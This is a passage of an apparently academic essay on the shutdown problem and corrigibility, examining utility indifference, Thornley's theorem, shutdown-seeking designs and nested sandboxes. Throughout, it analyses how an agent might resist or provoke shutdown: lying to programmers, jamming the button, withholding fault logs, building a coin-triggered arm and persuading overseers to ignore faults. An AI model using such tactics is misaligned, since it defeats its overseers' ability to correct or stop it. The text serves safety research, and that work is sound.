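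Holtman tries to use property rights to set the boundary of a shutdown. Suppose the agent subsidizes a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars. After a press it will probably stop paying, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club, or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. If the agent's property were clearly separate from everyone else's, "stop" could mean minimizing physical quantities such as motion and energy conversion in the parts of the world it owns. This settles the case of the club but works less well for the other examples. A motionless crane would count as stopped even if it left a load hanging over a street, and an agent that owned the power stations would have to cause a blackout.

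Designers can avoid these problems by defining shutdown more narrowly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) splits the state of the world into the environment and a flag that marks the agent as on or off. A shutdown permanently sets the flag to off, while the environment carries on. An inspector could easily check the flag, but the shutdown would count as a success even if the agent was lowering a steel beam at the time. Carey and Everitt's definition of a controllable agent covers such cases by separately requiring that shutting the agent down not be expected to harm people on balance. Applying that condition requires some knowledge of what people value.

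A "shutdown" can also leave the agent running. In Holtman's car factory, the button changes the reward for a new petrol car from 2 to −2 and leaves the reward for an electric car at 1, so after the press the agent switches to electric cars and keeps working. If a design's U_S rewards something other than stopping, a proof of Holtman's formal version of Desideratum 1 shows only that the agent accepts a change of goal. That is useful, but it doesn't meet the requirement as worded in English.

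### Keeping the equipment in working order

Desideratum 1 does not require the button, or the machinery that carries out the shutdown, to work. Repairing either is one of the broader conditions for corrigibility that the five desiderata leave out, and Thorstad also sets it aside.

The omission matters because, as Carey and Everitt point out, an agent with utility indifference may have no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. For example, suppose the warehouse robot needs a brake to shut down safely, and the brake will wear out unless the robot services it, which takes as long as packing one box. The probability of a press is 0.4 whether or not the robot services the brake.

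| | Service the brake | Skip the service |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 9 | 10 |
| Best available U_S after a press | 2 | 0 |
| Expected utility without the correction term | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Correction term f | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Expected utility with the correction term | 9 | 10 |

Without the correction term, the robot services the brake because it would lose utility if it could not stop. The correction term offsets that loss in advance, so the robot packs the extra box instead. If somebody then presses the button, the robot will have no working brake.

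Holtman found the same pattern in simulation, using a different correction term. A physical process was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. The uncorrected agent did this but the corrected agent did not, so after the press the corrected agent built electric cars for three steps and then produced nothing. Holtman added a sixth desideratum to cover such equipment.

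What counts as the button is also unclear. Holtman's 2020 paper distinguishes the digital signal in the agent's computing core from the physical terminal that produces it. An agent that is indifferent to the signal may still have a reason to dismantle the terminal for spare parts.

The best case that Desideratum 1 by itself requires maintenance relies on the decision or push reading. If the agent must shut down whenever people decide to stop it, or whenever they push the button, then a broken wire or a missing brake is a failure, and a U that meets the requirement must give the agent some reason to prevent it. On the observation reading, a broken wire can never produce a violation, because the agent doesn't observe the press. A worn-out brake is a borderline case even on this reading, since U may "incentivize shutdown" without making it possible.

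The paper's text favors the narrower answer. Soares and colleagues listed repair separately from tolerating shutdown, which suggests they saw it as an additional requirement. Desideratum 4 doesn't require repair either, because it concerns the subagents and successors an agent creates, and a rusting brake is neither. It seems best to say that a design can meet Desideratum 1 without maintaining anything, and to test maintenance as a separate requirement.

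Nayebi takes roughly this approach. The off switch counts as functional if an "off" reply from the person puts a waiting agent into the off state. A separate term in the agent's utility function protects this property by penalizing any difference between the expected state of the switch after the agent's action and what it would have been had the agent done nothing. This discourages the agent from breaking a working switch, but the penalty is the same in both directions, so the term alone would also discourage the agent from repairing a broken one. Preserving the switch and repairing it are therefore separate requirements, and a proof of one does not establish the other.

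### Questions to answer before testing

An assessor should get written answers to these questions before testing a design against any of the five desiderata, because the other four also refer to the button, to shutdown commands or to what happens "otherwise".

1. Does "pressed" mean the decision, the push, the signal or the observation, and which of them appears in the designer's proof?
2. If these events come apart, what does the agent do? In particular, does a silent channel mean "carry on" or "stop"?
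3. Which machines, processes and other agents have to stop, how soon, and what may the agent do in the meantime to avoid causing harm?
4. Does U_S evaluate only the agent's last action or also what its earlier actions left behind, and who has looked for perverse ways to score well on it?
5. Who keeps the button and the stopping equipment in working order? If the answer is the agent, which part of U gives it a reason to preserve them, and which part gives it a reason to repair them?

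## Deciding what counts as causing or preventing the press

Soares and colleagues do not define "prevent" in Desideratum 2 or "cause" in Desideratum 3. For each word, they describe one kind of action that qualifies and prove that a badly chosen U rewards that action.

### Actions that pay to move the odds

The proofs combine U_N and U_S without a correction term, and shutting down after a press is worth a fixed amount, c_high. The agent has an ordinary first action, the default, and a manipulative one. As before, v_N is what a first action is worth by U_N if nobody presses. Inequality 8 describes manipulation that makes a press less likely:

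v_N(default) > v_N(prevent) and p(Pr ; default) > p(Pr ; prevent)

Inequality 9 describes manipulation that makes a press more likely:

v_N(default) > v_N(cause) and p(Pr ; default) < p(Pr ; cause)

In both cases the agent gives up some U_N to change the probability of a press. Jamming the button or lying to the programmers would usually count, since either takes time away from the job.

Soares and colleagues say that inequality 8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and they say the same of inequality 9. Their counterexample to sufficiency is an agent that works harder to make a new subagent corrigible. The extra work lowers U_N and also helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible, so they are less likely to press the button. This action satisfies inequality 8, but it is honest safety work. The inequality isn't necessary because an agent can tell a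 manipulative lie without lowering U_N, in which case v_N is the same for both actions. Managing the news doesn't fit this pattern, since it raises v_N.

An assessor who used inequality 8 as a definition of manipulation would therefore fail the honest agent and pass the agent that tells the free lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that possible notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that there is no consensus on a definition. The honest safety work differs from the lie mainly in covertness and harm, neither of which appears in the inequalities.

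The ordinary meaning of "prevent" may help distinguish these cases. A careful driver makes it less likely that the police will pull her over, but few people would say that she prevents them from doing so. On this view, an agent prevents a press if it hides people's reasons for pressing, but not if it removes those reasons. This seems to be the natural reading of Desideratum 2, but it makes the requirement depend on how the agent changes the probability of a press, which can't be determined from U's expected value alone.

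Both inequalities also need a baseline. If three honest ways of working lead to a press with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the choice of baseline determines which of them "prevent" a press. Soares and colleagues assume that a baseline exists but don't say how to find it.

### How much a shutdown should be worth

U incentivizes the preventing action over the default if c_high is below one threshold (Theorem 1), and incentivizes the causing action if c_high is above another (Theorem 2). Suppose that the default is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that either manipulation reduces utility by 1.

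| | Default | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_N | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Probability of a press | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected value of U | 5 + 0.5 × c_high | 8.1 + 0.1 × c_high | 0.9 + 0.9 × c_high |

Prevention beats the default when 8.1 + 0.1 × c_high > 5 + 0.5 × c_high, which holds when c_high is below 7.75. The general formula in the proof of Theorem 1 gives the same threshold. The cost times the default's probability of no press is divided by the change in probability, and the result is subtracted from v_N of the preventing action: 9 − (1 × 0.5)/0.4 = 7.75. Causing a press beats the default when 0.9 + 0.9 × c_high > 5 + 0.5 × c_high, which holds when c_high is above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent does its job and leaves the button alone.

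If manipulation reduces utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that c_high must move closer to the utility available without a press as the loss from manipulation shrinks. Equation 10 sets c_high exactly equal to the utility available without a press, which is 10 here. A more capable agent can probably lie or tamper with less loss of utility, so a value that was safe in testing may become unsafe later even if nobody changes U.

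The safe range is also lopsided. If the action that causes or prevents the press lowers U_N by 1, the range extends 2.25 below 10 but only 0.25 above, because the agent bears that loss only when nobody presses. An agent that prevents a press will probably bear the loss, while an agent that causes one will probably escape it. If the causing action makes a press certain, the loss doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent prefers that action whenever c_high exceeds 10, however much it lowers U_N. A shutdown payoff that is slightly too high is therefore more dangerous than one that is slightly too low.

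### Incentive, price, attempt and influence

The correction term of utility indifference removes the need to guess c_high, and by Theorem 4 the agent will then pay nothing to change the probability of a press. Whether that satisfies Desiderata 2 and 3 depends on what they forbid. At least four readings are in use:

- No incentive: changing the probability of a press never adds to the expected value of U.
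- No willingness to pay: the agent never gives up any U_N to change that probability.
- No attempt: the agent never acts in order to change it.
- No influence: the agent's behavior leaves the probability where it would otherwise have been.

The following cases separate them for Desideratum 2. All use a default worth 10 with a press probability of 0.5.

| Case | No incentive | No willingness to pay | No attempt | No influence |
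|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_high is 9, and the agent tells a free lie that cuts the probability of a press to 0.1 | Fails | Passes if the cheapest other lie costs 1 | Fails | Fails |
| c_high is 2, and the agent spends 1 on cutting what turns out to be a dummy wire | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| With the correction term, the agent finds a better way to work, and its happier programmers press less often | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
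| With the correction term, a free lie ties with saying nothing, and the agent picks the lie at random | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Fails |

In the lying case, the agent expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 from the lie and 9.5 from the default. It won't pay 1 for the lie, but it would pay up to about 0.44. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, "no incentive" and "no willingness to pay" are therefore equivalent if the price can be arbitrarily small. If a tester offers only a few prices, the agent may refuse them all and still have an incentive. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes the agents in a later proposal by Thornley as taking no costly actions to avoid shutdown, which doesn't rule out free ones.

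An agent can also be willing to give up a lot to prevent a shutdown. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts and is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If it is also indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and working through tomorrow without finding anything, it will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more. Patience helps make an agent useful, so designers can't simply remove it, but they might try to make manipulation require a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

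"No incentive" and "no attempt" can differ even when the agent understands its situation perfectly, because the 2015 paper defines incentives by comparing actions in pairs. Suppose U assigns 9 to the default action, 9.5 to lying and 10 to sending an honest progress report. U then incentivizes lying over the default, but the agent sends the report. The pairwise comparison still matters because the agent would lie if it could not send a report.

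### Free interference and side effects

When interfering loses the agent no utility, the only safe value for a fixed c_high is 10. The agent has an incentive to prevent the press if c_high is lower and to cause it if c_high is higher. At exactly 10, or with the correction term, all the options tie, so U gives the agent no incentive either to interfere or to refrain. If the agent had nine ways to block the button at no loss of utility and one way to leave it alone, and chose among the ten at random, it would block the button 90% of the time. Soares and colleagues' model has no rule for breaking ties. A designer who relies on indifference has to add one, and whether the agent meets Desideratum 2 in practice depends on that rule.

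Side effects are more common than ties. Suppose the agent, now with the correction term, can use an old packing method worth 10 with a press probability of 0.5, or a new one worth 12 with a press probability of 0.1. The totals are 10 and 12, so by the 2015 definition U incentivizes the new method over the old. Taken literally, this looks like an incentive to do something that lowers the chance of a press, but nobody would want the agent to pack badly so that people stay more likely to press the button.

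*Agent Incentives* (2021) offers a way to separate the two effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it would matter to the agent to choose its influence on that variable independently of its other effects. In the packing example, the variable is whether someone presses the button. If the probability of a press after the new method went back up to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the total would still be 12, so the agent has no such incentive. Without the correction term and with c_high at 2, the new method would be worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11 if the probability of a press were 0.1 and 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 if it were 0.5, so the agent would gain 4 from the lower probability alone.

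This test fits the wording of Desideratum 2 better than the pairwise comparison does, but an agent can pass it and still influence whether the button is pressed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, distinguish an agent that doesn't intend to affect part of the world from one that tries not to influence it and one that tries to keep it constant. An agent with no incentive to control something may still affect it systematically while pursuing another goal. They therefore also require that part of the world to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Their example is a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet.

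People's access to a shutdown button may not be stable in this sense. For example, the robot might store its boxes in the corridor leading to the button because that is the nearest free space. It would then block people's path every day, even though it has no incentive to keep them away. Changing how U treats a press wouldn't help, but moving the button might. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example of harmful ordinary behavior can show that a system is unstable, but that proving a system is stable remains an open problem.

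Requiring the agent to have no influence on whether the shutdown button is pressed would be too strict. Programmers make that decision partly by looking at what the agent does, so the agent would have to hide its work from them to have no effect on it.

### What follows from "don't try"

Thornley restates the two requirements as one: agents should not "try to prevent or cause" a press. This moves the test from the function U to the agent's choices, and covers agents that don't maximize expected utility. To make "try" precise, Thornley defines a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options:

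- Leave: people keep control of the button, and the agent thinks that they will press it with probability g.
- Prevent: the agent lowers that probability to f.
- Cause: the agent raises it to h.

The choice affects only the chance that the button is pressed. It uses no resources and doesn't change the agent's work or what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed. An agent is "shutdown-averse" if it reliably chooses Prevent and "shutdown-seeking" if it reliably chooses Cause. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so cutting a dummy wire would count as trying to prevent the press if the agent thought the wire was live.

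Thornley's first theorem says when an agent's preferences lead it to interfere. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning assignments of probabilities to whole courses of events, and has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step and uses those predictions to compare its present actions.
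3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
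6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and Cause if it has the opposite preference.

The proof removes every difference between the options except the probability of a press. Backward Induction turns each action into a gamble between "pressed" and "unpressed". Conditions 3 and 4 make the pressed outcomes equally good whichever action led to them, and do the same for the unpressed outcomes. Transitivity and Option Set Independence let the agent combine these comparisons. By Better Chances, the agent then prefers the action that gives the preferred outcome the highest probability. If the probabilities of a press are f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, and the values are 10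 for "unpressed" and 9.99 for "pressed", the three options are worth 9.999, 9.995 and 9.991, so the agent chooses Prevent, which is worth 0.004 more than the next best option.

This is the case of free interference again, for a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers. Theorems 1 and 2 show that incentives exist, and Thornley's theorem gives conditions under which an agent acts on them. His theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. An assessor also can't use it to determine whether the robot in the corridor is trying to prevent a press, because a shutdown-influencing state excludes side effects by definition.

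An agent that has such a preference and still leaves the button alone must violate one of the six conditions. The obvious candidate is the third, which the agent could be made to violate by training it to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that this could provide real assurance. An agent trained not to block the button might still use misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Its aversion might cover only the methods that came up in training, or be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. There also seems to be no simple formula for deciding which actions count as manipulating the button, which is a problem for training as well as for proofs.

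Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores the fact that people usually ask an agent to shut down before reaching for the button. For example, his dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, an agent that treats the request as a warning, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, could come to prefer shutdown while still meeting all six conditions. An agent could also care about respecting the request itself, but then it would no longer satisfy condition 3. Both replies assume that the agent cares about people's preferences or about the harm they fear, and a designer whose U_N may be flawed cannot take that for granted.

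Thorstad's reply also matters for Desideratum 3. By Thornley's theorem, an agent that comes to prefer shutdown and still meets the six conditions will reliably choose Cause, so it will try to bring about shutdown instead of resisting it.

### Judging the agent by what it does

Carey and Everitt avoid incentives and intentions altogether. Their requirement, shutdown instructability, concerns an agent's behavior and its results, so a tester doesn't have to look inside the agent or assume that it maximizes anything. It has three conditions:

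- The agent is obedient. If a person requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down.
- The agent ensures that the person is vigilant. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can see and how the agent actually behaves, they would expect a better result from shutting it down than from letting it continue.
- The agent is cautious. Shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level.

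The condition of caution closes a loophole that would let an agent avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by rebuilding a hospital's systems so that nothing works without it. Nobody would be blocking the button, but a vigilant person would have good reason not to press it.

An agent is instructable relative to a particular person. Suppose an agent reports its faults in a technical log. An engineer who reads the log and requests shutdown when necessary is vigilant, while a manager who can't interpret it may not be. The same agent, with the same U, could therefore be instructable for the engineer but not for the manager. Desiderata 2 and 3 also depend on people, because people affect the probability of a press, but neither desideratum requires anyone to press at the right time.

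An agent can pass either test and fail the other. An agent with no incentive to affect the press can meet Desideratum 2 while leaving its overseer badly informed, which is why Carey and Everitt say that indifference methods don't ensure vigilance. Their definition also lets a vigilant person request shutdown more often than necessary, so an agent that talks people into pressing every morning could satisfy all three conditions, provided that shutting down does no harm, and clearly break Desideratum 3. An agent that lies to stop a needless press could also satisfy them, because vigilance requires a request only when one is needed, whereas Desideratum 2 makes no exception for needless presses.

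Requiring vigilance may also allow some deception about needed shutdowns. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault on 10% of days. Letting the agent continue is worth −20 to the person on those days and 10 on other days, while a shutdown is worth 0. If the agent shares its log, the person presses the button on the faulty days. If it withholds the log, the expected value of letting it continue is 0.1 × −20 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so not pressing counts as vigilant, because vigilance depends on the information available. The agent has lowered the probability of a press from 0.1 to 0 and still meets the requirement. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition appears to guarantee this only when continuing looks bad given the information the person still has.

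*Corrigibility* acknowledges that other forms of manipulation are possible. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. As long as the total effect is good, a vigilant person need not request shutdown.

### Whether causing a press is always bad

Desideratum 3 addresses what an agent might do to get someone to press the button. Suppose that c_high is 20 in the earlier example, so that the default is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. The robot can't reach its own button, but it can smash the shelves. Smashing them reduces v_N to 0 and raises the probability of a press to 0.95, for a total of 0.95 × 20 = 19. This is more than 15, so the robot smashes the shelves. Soares and colleagues point out that because the button is there to let people stop bad behavior, behaving badly is an effective way to get it pressed.

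*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless proposes building agents whose only final goal is to shut down. The designers put obstacles between the agent and its shutdown button, and remove them in exchange for useful work. If they are worried about hacking, they lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent without that skill has to work for its shutdown. If it acquires the skill, it opens the safe and switches itself off instead of using the skill on people, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

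Goldstein and Robinson separate two worries about manipulation. The agent might harm people to make them press the button, or people might have to press it so often that the agent is useless. They answer both by proposing that designers improve the agent's environment. If an agent meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its designers can learn from this and try again. The designers might also punish misbehavior with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the agent just enough computing power to stay on but too little to keep manipulating anyone. Doing the work would then be the quicker way for the agent to get shut down. Goldstein and Robinson think a decisive objection would have to show that no suitable environment is possible, though they are open to that being true for a superintelligent agent.

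This sets the burden of proof in the proposal's favor. Trying again is a good response if the agent provokes its owners with disturbing pictures, but a poor one if it starts a fire. The agent will choose between such methods by how well they work, not by how easily its owners can recover. The approach looks strongest for agents that can do little harm before anyone reaches the button, which are also the agents that least need the tripwire.

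Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, enclosures that limit what a program can reach. The button lies outside a deliberately weak inner sandbox and inside an outer one that is as strong as possible. The agent's primary goal is shutdown, and its secondary goal is useful work. Any worrying ability should give the agent a quick way to the button. For example, the designers could let the agent reach the button by solving puzzles about other people's thoughts, and make those puzzles easier than manipulating people, so an agent able to manipulate its users would have an easier way to switch itself off.

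However, a useful agent has to communicate with people, and it may learn to manipulate them before it can solve the puzzles. Conitzer gives an informal proof that the arrangement would prevent dangerous AI, and uses it to show how much one must assume. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a lower set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger. That AI must choose to press the button at once, and people must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and presents the method as an addition to other safety measures.

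Both designs break Desideratum 3 on purpose, so neither counts as a solution to the 2015 list. They raise the question of whether the list should include that requirement. Thorstad omits it because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

An agent that discovers its own faults gives us a good reason not to read Desideratum 3 as a ban on any influence over the press. Suppose the warehouse robot finds a crack in its brake and tells the programmers, which raises the probability of a press from 0.05 to 0.9. A ban on any influence would forbid the report. But Soares and colleagues' broader condition on repair requires such a report, and they probably didn't mean to forbid in one list what they had asked for in the other. The robot could satisfy both Desideratum 3 and the repair condition if it has some other reason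 to keep people informed and the resulting press adds nothing to U.

Dropping the requirement allows the honest report, but may also allow the smashed shelves. Thorstad still requires agents to pursue their goals competently, which rules out smashing shelves for a robot whose goal is to pack boxes, because it is not a competent way to pack. This doesn't rule it out for an agent whose goal is to shut down, since provoking people may be the most competent way to do that. A designer who drops the ban on causing a press therefore needs another requirement to forbid harmful ways of causing one.

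## Reading "otherwise" as conditioning on no press

Desideratum 5 requires a U-agent to maximize U_N "otherwise". This is easy to apply once the agent knows that nobody has pressed the button, because it then takes the second action that maximizes U_N. It is harder to apply to the first action, which the agent chooses before it knows whether anyone will press the button, so the designer has to decide which futures the agent should average over.

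### Three ways to plan before the press

There are at least three candidates for what the agent should maximize when it picks a_1:

- E[U_N ; a_1], using the true probability of a press. The agent counts every case at its ordinary weight, including those in which somebody presses the button and it shuts down.
- E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1], conditioning on no press. The agent counts only the cases without a press.
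- E[U_N | do(O ∉ Press) ; a_1], imposing no press. The agent supposes that something outside its world holds the button up, whatever happens.

The first candidate brings back the original problem. Suppose the warehouse robot packs nothing once it has shut down. Going straight to work is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and first persuading the programmers not to press the button is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot therefore persuades them, which violates Desideratum 2. Conditioning on no press changes the comparison to 10 against 9, so the robot goes straight to work. Imposing no press gives the same result, provided that presses are independent of how the packing is going.

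### Theorem 5

Soares and colleagues adopted the second candidate. They state in Theorem 5 that a U-agent chooses its first action exactly like a U_N-agent that believes nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the U-agent also chooses its second action like a U_N-agent.

By Theorem 4, the expected value of U after a_1 is E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1], which is also the value the believing U_N-agent would calculate. When there is no press, U is the same function as U_N, so both agents rank the second actions identically.

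The imagined U_N-agent treats "no press" as a fact it has learned, and revises its beliefs about everything that correlates with a press. Carey and Everitt describe the U-agent as "effectively assuming" that a shutdown instruction cannot occur. Armstrong and O'Rourke list this among the goals of indifference methods under the name "effective disbelief", meaning that the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. That may be useful when the agent has no way to link the event to the things it cares about, but a shutdown button within its reach does not meet that condition.

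### The coin and the arm

In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent makes one observation with two parts: whether the button was pressed and how a fair coin landed. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, with or without a press. The agent can either watch the coin or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

The paper doesn't say how often people press the button. Suppose they do so with probability 0.2, regardless of the coin.

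| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tails, no press | 0.4 | 0 |
| Heads, press | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tails, press | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of no press | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of heads given no press | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 |
| Expected U_N given no press | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10 |

The agent builds the arm, although the coin is still fair and the expected value of U_N at the true probabilities is 5 with or without it. The arm only ensures that the button is pressed when the coin lands tails, so conditioning on no press leaves those cases out of the calculation.

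The agent doesn't need a false belief about the coin to act this way. Suppose U_S assigns 2 to shutting down. The correction term is then 5 − 2 = 3 after watching and 10 − 2 = 8 after building the arm. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails, it shuts down and receives 2 + 8 = 10, the same as for heads. The correction term makes up the full difference, so the agent can know that tails comes up half the time, and teaching it more about coins would not change its choice.

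The agent would sacrifice almost 5 units of U_N to build a perfect arm. The arm doesn't have to be reliable, since one that misses half of the tails would still raise the probability of heads given no press to 2/3 and the value of the action to about 6.7.

(At one point the paper describes the arm as acting "in the unlucky case that the coin comes up heads". This must be a slip, since its own numbers make tails the unlucky side.)

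The agent's incentive to cause a press depends on when it sees the coin. In the example, it learns about the coin and the press together. In a longer model that recalculates the correction term after every observation, an agent that had already seen tails would expect 0 from U_N without a press, so its compensation for a press would also be 0 and it would have no reason to reach for the button. To gain anything, it has to set up the arm before the toss and avoid looking at the coin until the arm has acted. An assessor who gives an agent bad news and waits for it to reach for the button will therefore probably see nothing, and should instead look at what the agent builds beforehand.

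### The same coin with the button held up

If the agent imposes "no press" instead of conditioning on it, the causes keep their ordinary probabilities, as they do when someone holds the barometer needle by hand. The coin therefore lands heads half the time whether or not the arm exists.

- Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If the arm uses up even 0.1 of U_N, building it is worth 4.9 and the agent watches. If it uses up none, the two actions tie and the designer needs a tie-breaking rule. *a shutdown problem proposal* describes a design based on interventions and explains that its agent acts as though no mechanism would cause a press. The arm is such a mechanism, so this kind of agent has no reason to build it. This doesn't settle whether a complete utility function built on interventions behaves well.

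### Wild gambles and bad bets

Soares and colleagues warn that the agent's preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose the warehouse robot can pack 10 boxes for certain, or try a risky method that packs 100 boxes with probability 0.01 and otherwise packs none. If it also builds an arm that presses the button whenever the risky method fails, the button stays unpressed only when that method succeeds. The robot then values the risky method at 100 boxes and the safe one at 10.

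Over 100 such days, the robot would on average pack 100 boxes instead of 1,000 and shut down on 99 days. It nevertheless acts exactly as Theorem 5 describes. The robot would fail Thorstad's competence requirement on any ordinary understanding of "competence", although the word doesn't provide a formula for assessing it.

Conditioning also distorts choices that have no effect on the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers an agent that wants paperclips and can bet on its own shutdown. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. If the probability of a press is 0.4, the expected change is 0.6 − 400,000, a loss of almost 400,000 paperclips. The U-agent values the bet at +1 and accepts. Using an intervention to keep the button unpressed would not fix this, because the bet is also worth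 +1 under that assumption.

### How Desiderata 3 and 2 fail

The arm presses the button in cases where people would have left it alone, and U gives building the arm a higher expected value than watching. By the 2015 definition, that is an incentive to cause a press, so U breaks Desideratum 3. An agent that cannot reach its button can do something worse by committing itself, before the toss, to doing damage if the coin lands tails, so that the programmers press the button.

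The agent breaches Desideratum 2 in the reverse case, where an arm that presses the button on heads already exists. If the agent leaves the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on tails, and v_N is 0. If it removes the arm, v_N returns to 5. The agent therefore has an incentive to remove something that would have caused a press, and will give up almost 5 units of U_N to do so.

The programmers can take the place of the existing arm, which makes the problem more serious than it may look with a coin. Suppose the robot's U_N is meant to count packed boxes but counts sealed ones. On half of all days, a delivery error leaves the robot with empty cartons, which it can seal for a score of 100. On the other days it scores 10. The programmers press the button whenever they see it sealing empty cartons, so the days without a press are all ordinary ones and v_N is 10. If the robot could persuade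 the programmers not to mind the empty cartons, v_N would rise to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. Soares and colleagues describe this danger in general terms, saying that the agent has an incentive to modify programmers who would respond to its "very good news" by shutting it down. The incentive is strongest where U_N is most badly wrong, which is also where people most need the button.

Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, utility indifference produces an agent that obeys any shutdown request a vigilant person would make. One condition is that an agent maximizing E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1] always leaves the person vigilant. The robot with the cartons violates this condition because it gains by making people overlook a visible fault, so the result does not cover it. The proof is sound, but for a system with access to its overseers, the condition assumes much of what a designer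 would want to establish.

An agent can manage the news without changing how often presses occur. Suppose people press the button on half of all days, on a timetable unrelated to the coin. The agent builds a device that presses the button on tails and blocks it on heads. The overall probability of a press stays at 0.5, but v_N rises from 5 to 10. The device both causes and prevents presses, yet it satisfies any version of Desiderata 2 and 3 based only on the total probability. An assessor therefore has to check how an action changes the chance of a press in each circumstance separately, such as after heads and after tails, or on days with and without empty cartons.

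### The comparison with evidential decision theory

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a dispute about how to choose rationally. Causal decision theory recommends the act expected to do the most good. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow explains the complaint that evidential decision theory favors acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. In the standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner may give up smoking because it would be a sign of the gene, even though quitting doesn't remove the gene.

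Soares and colleagues say that their agent's behavior "seems reminiscent" of this, and quote the philosopher David Lewis's description of the evidential theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The resemblance is real but loose, because an evidential agent whose goal was U_N would have no reason to build the arm. Building it is no evidence about a fair coin, so E[U_N] is 5 either way. An agent that judges its actions strictly by their causal effects, on the other hand, will still build the arm if its goal is U, because U contains an average over the cases without a press. Changing the agent's decision theory while leaving U alone would therefore not solve the problem. The designer has to change how U handles the supposition that no press occurs, and Soares and colleagues suggest trying counterfactual instead of conditional reasoning there.

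The correction term isn't essential to the failure. Arbital's article on utility indifference examines a function that has no such term and mixes the two goals in fixed proportions, for example:

0.75 × E[U_N | no press ; a_1] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press ; a_1]

In the coin example, with shutdown again worth 2, watching scores 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25 and the arm scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 0.99 probability of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes, which makes the future look much better in the cases without a press. The article calls a button used this way an "outcome pump".

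### Tegmark's question

Two different functions have now failed in the same way. The physicist Max Tegmark asked Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of the 2015 paper, whether every U that makes an agent maximize U_N until a press and U_S afterwards would have the same bad consequences, including functions that combine U_N and U_S in non-linear ways.

Fallenstein's answer was that the question is either trivial or underspecified. The argument looks at the agent's policy instead of its utility function. In the three-step model, a policy consists of a first action and a rule that assigns a second action to each observation. The 2015 function produces this one:

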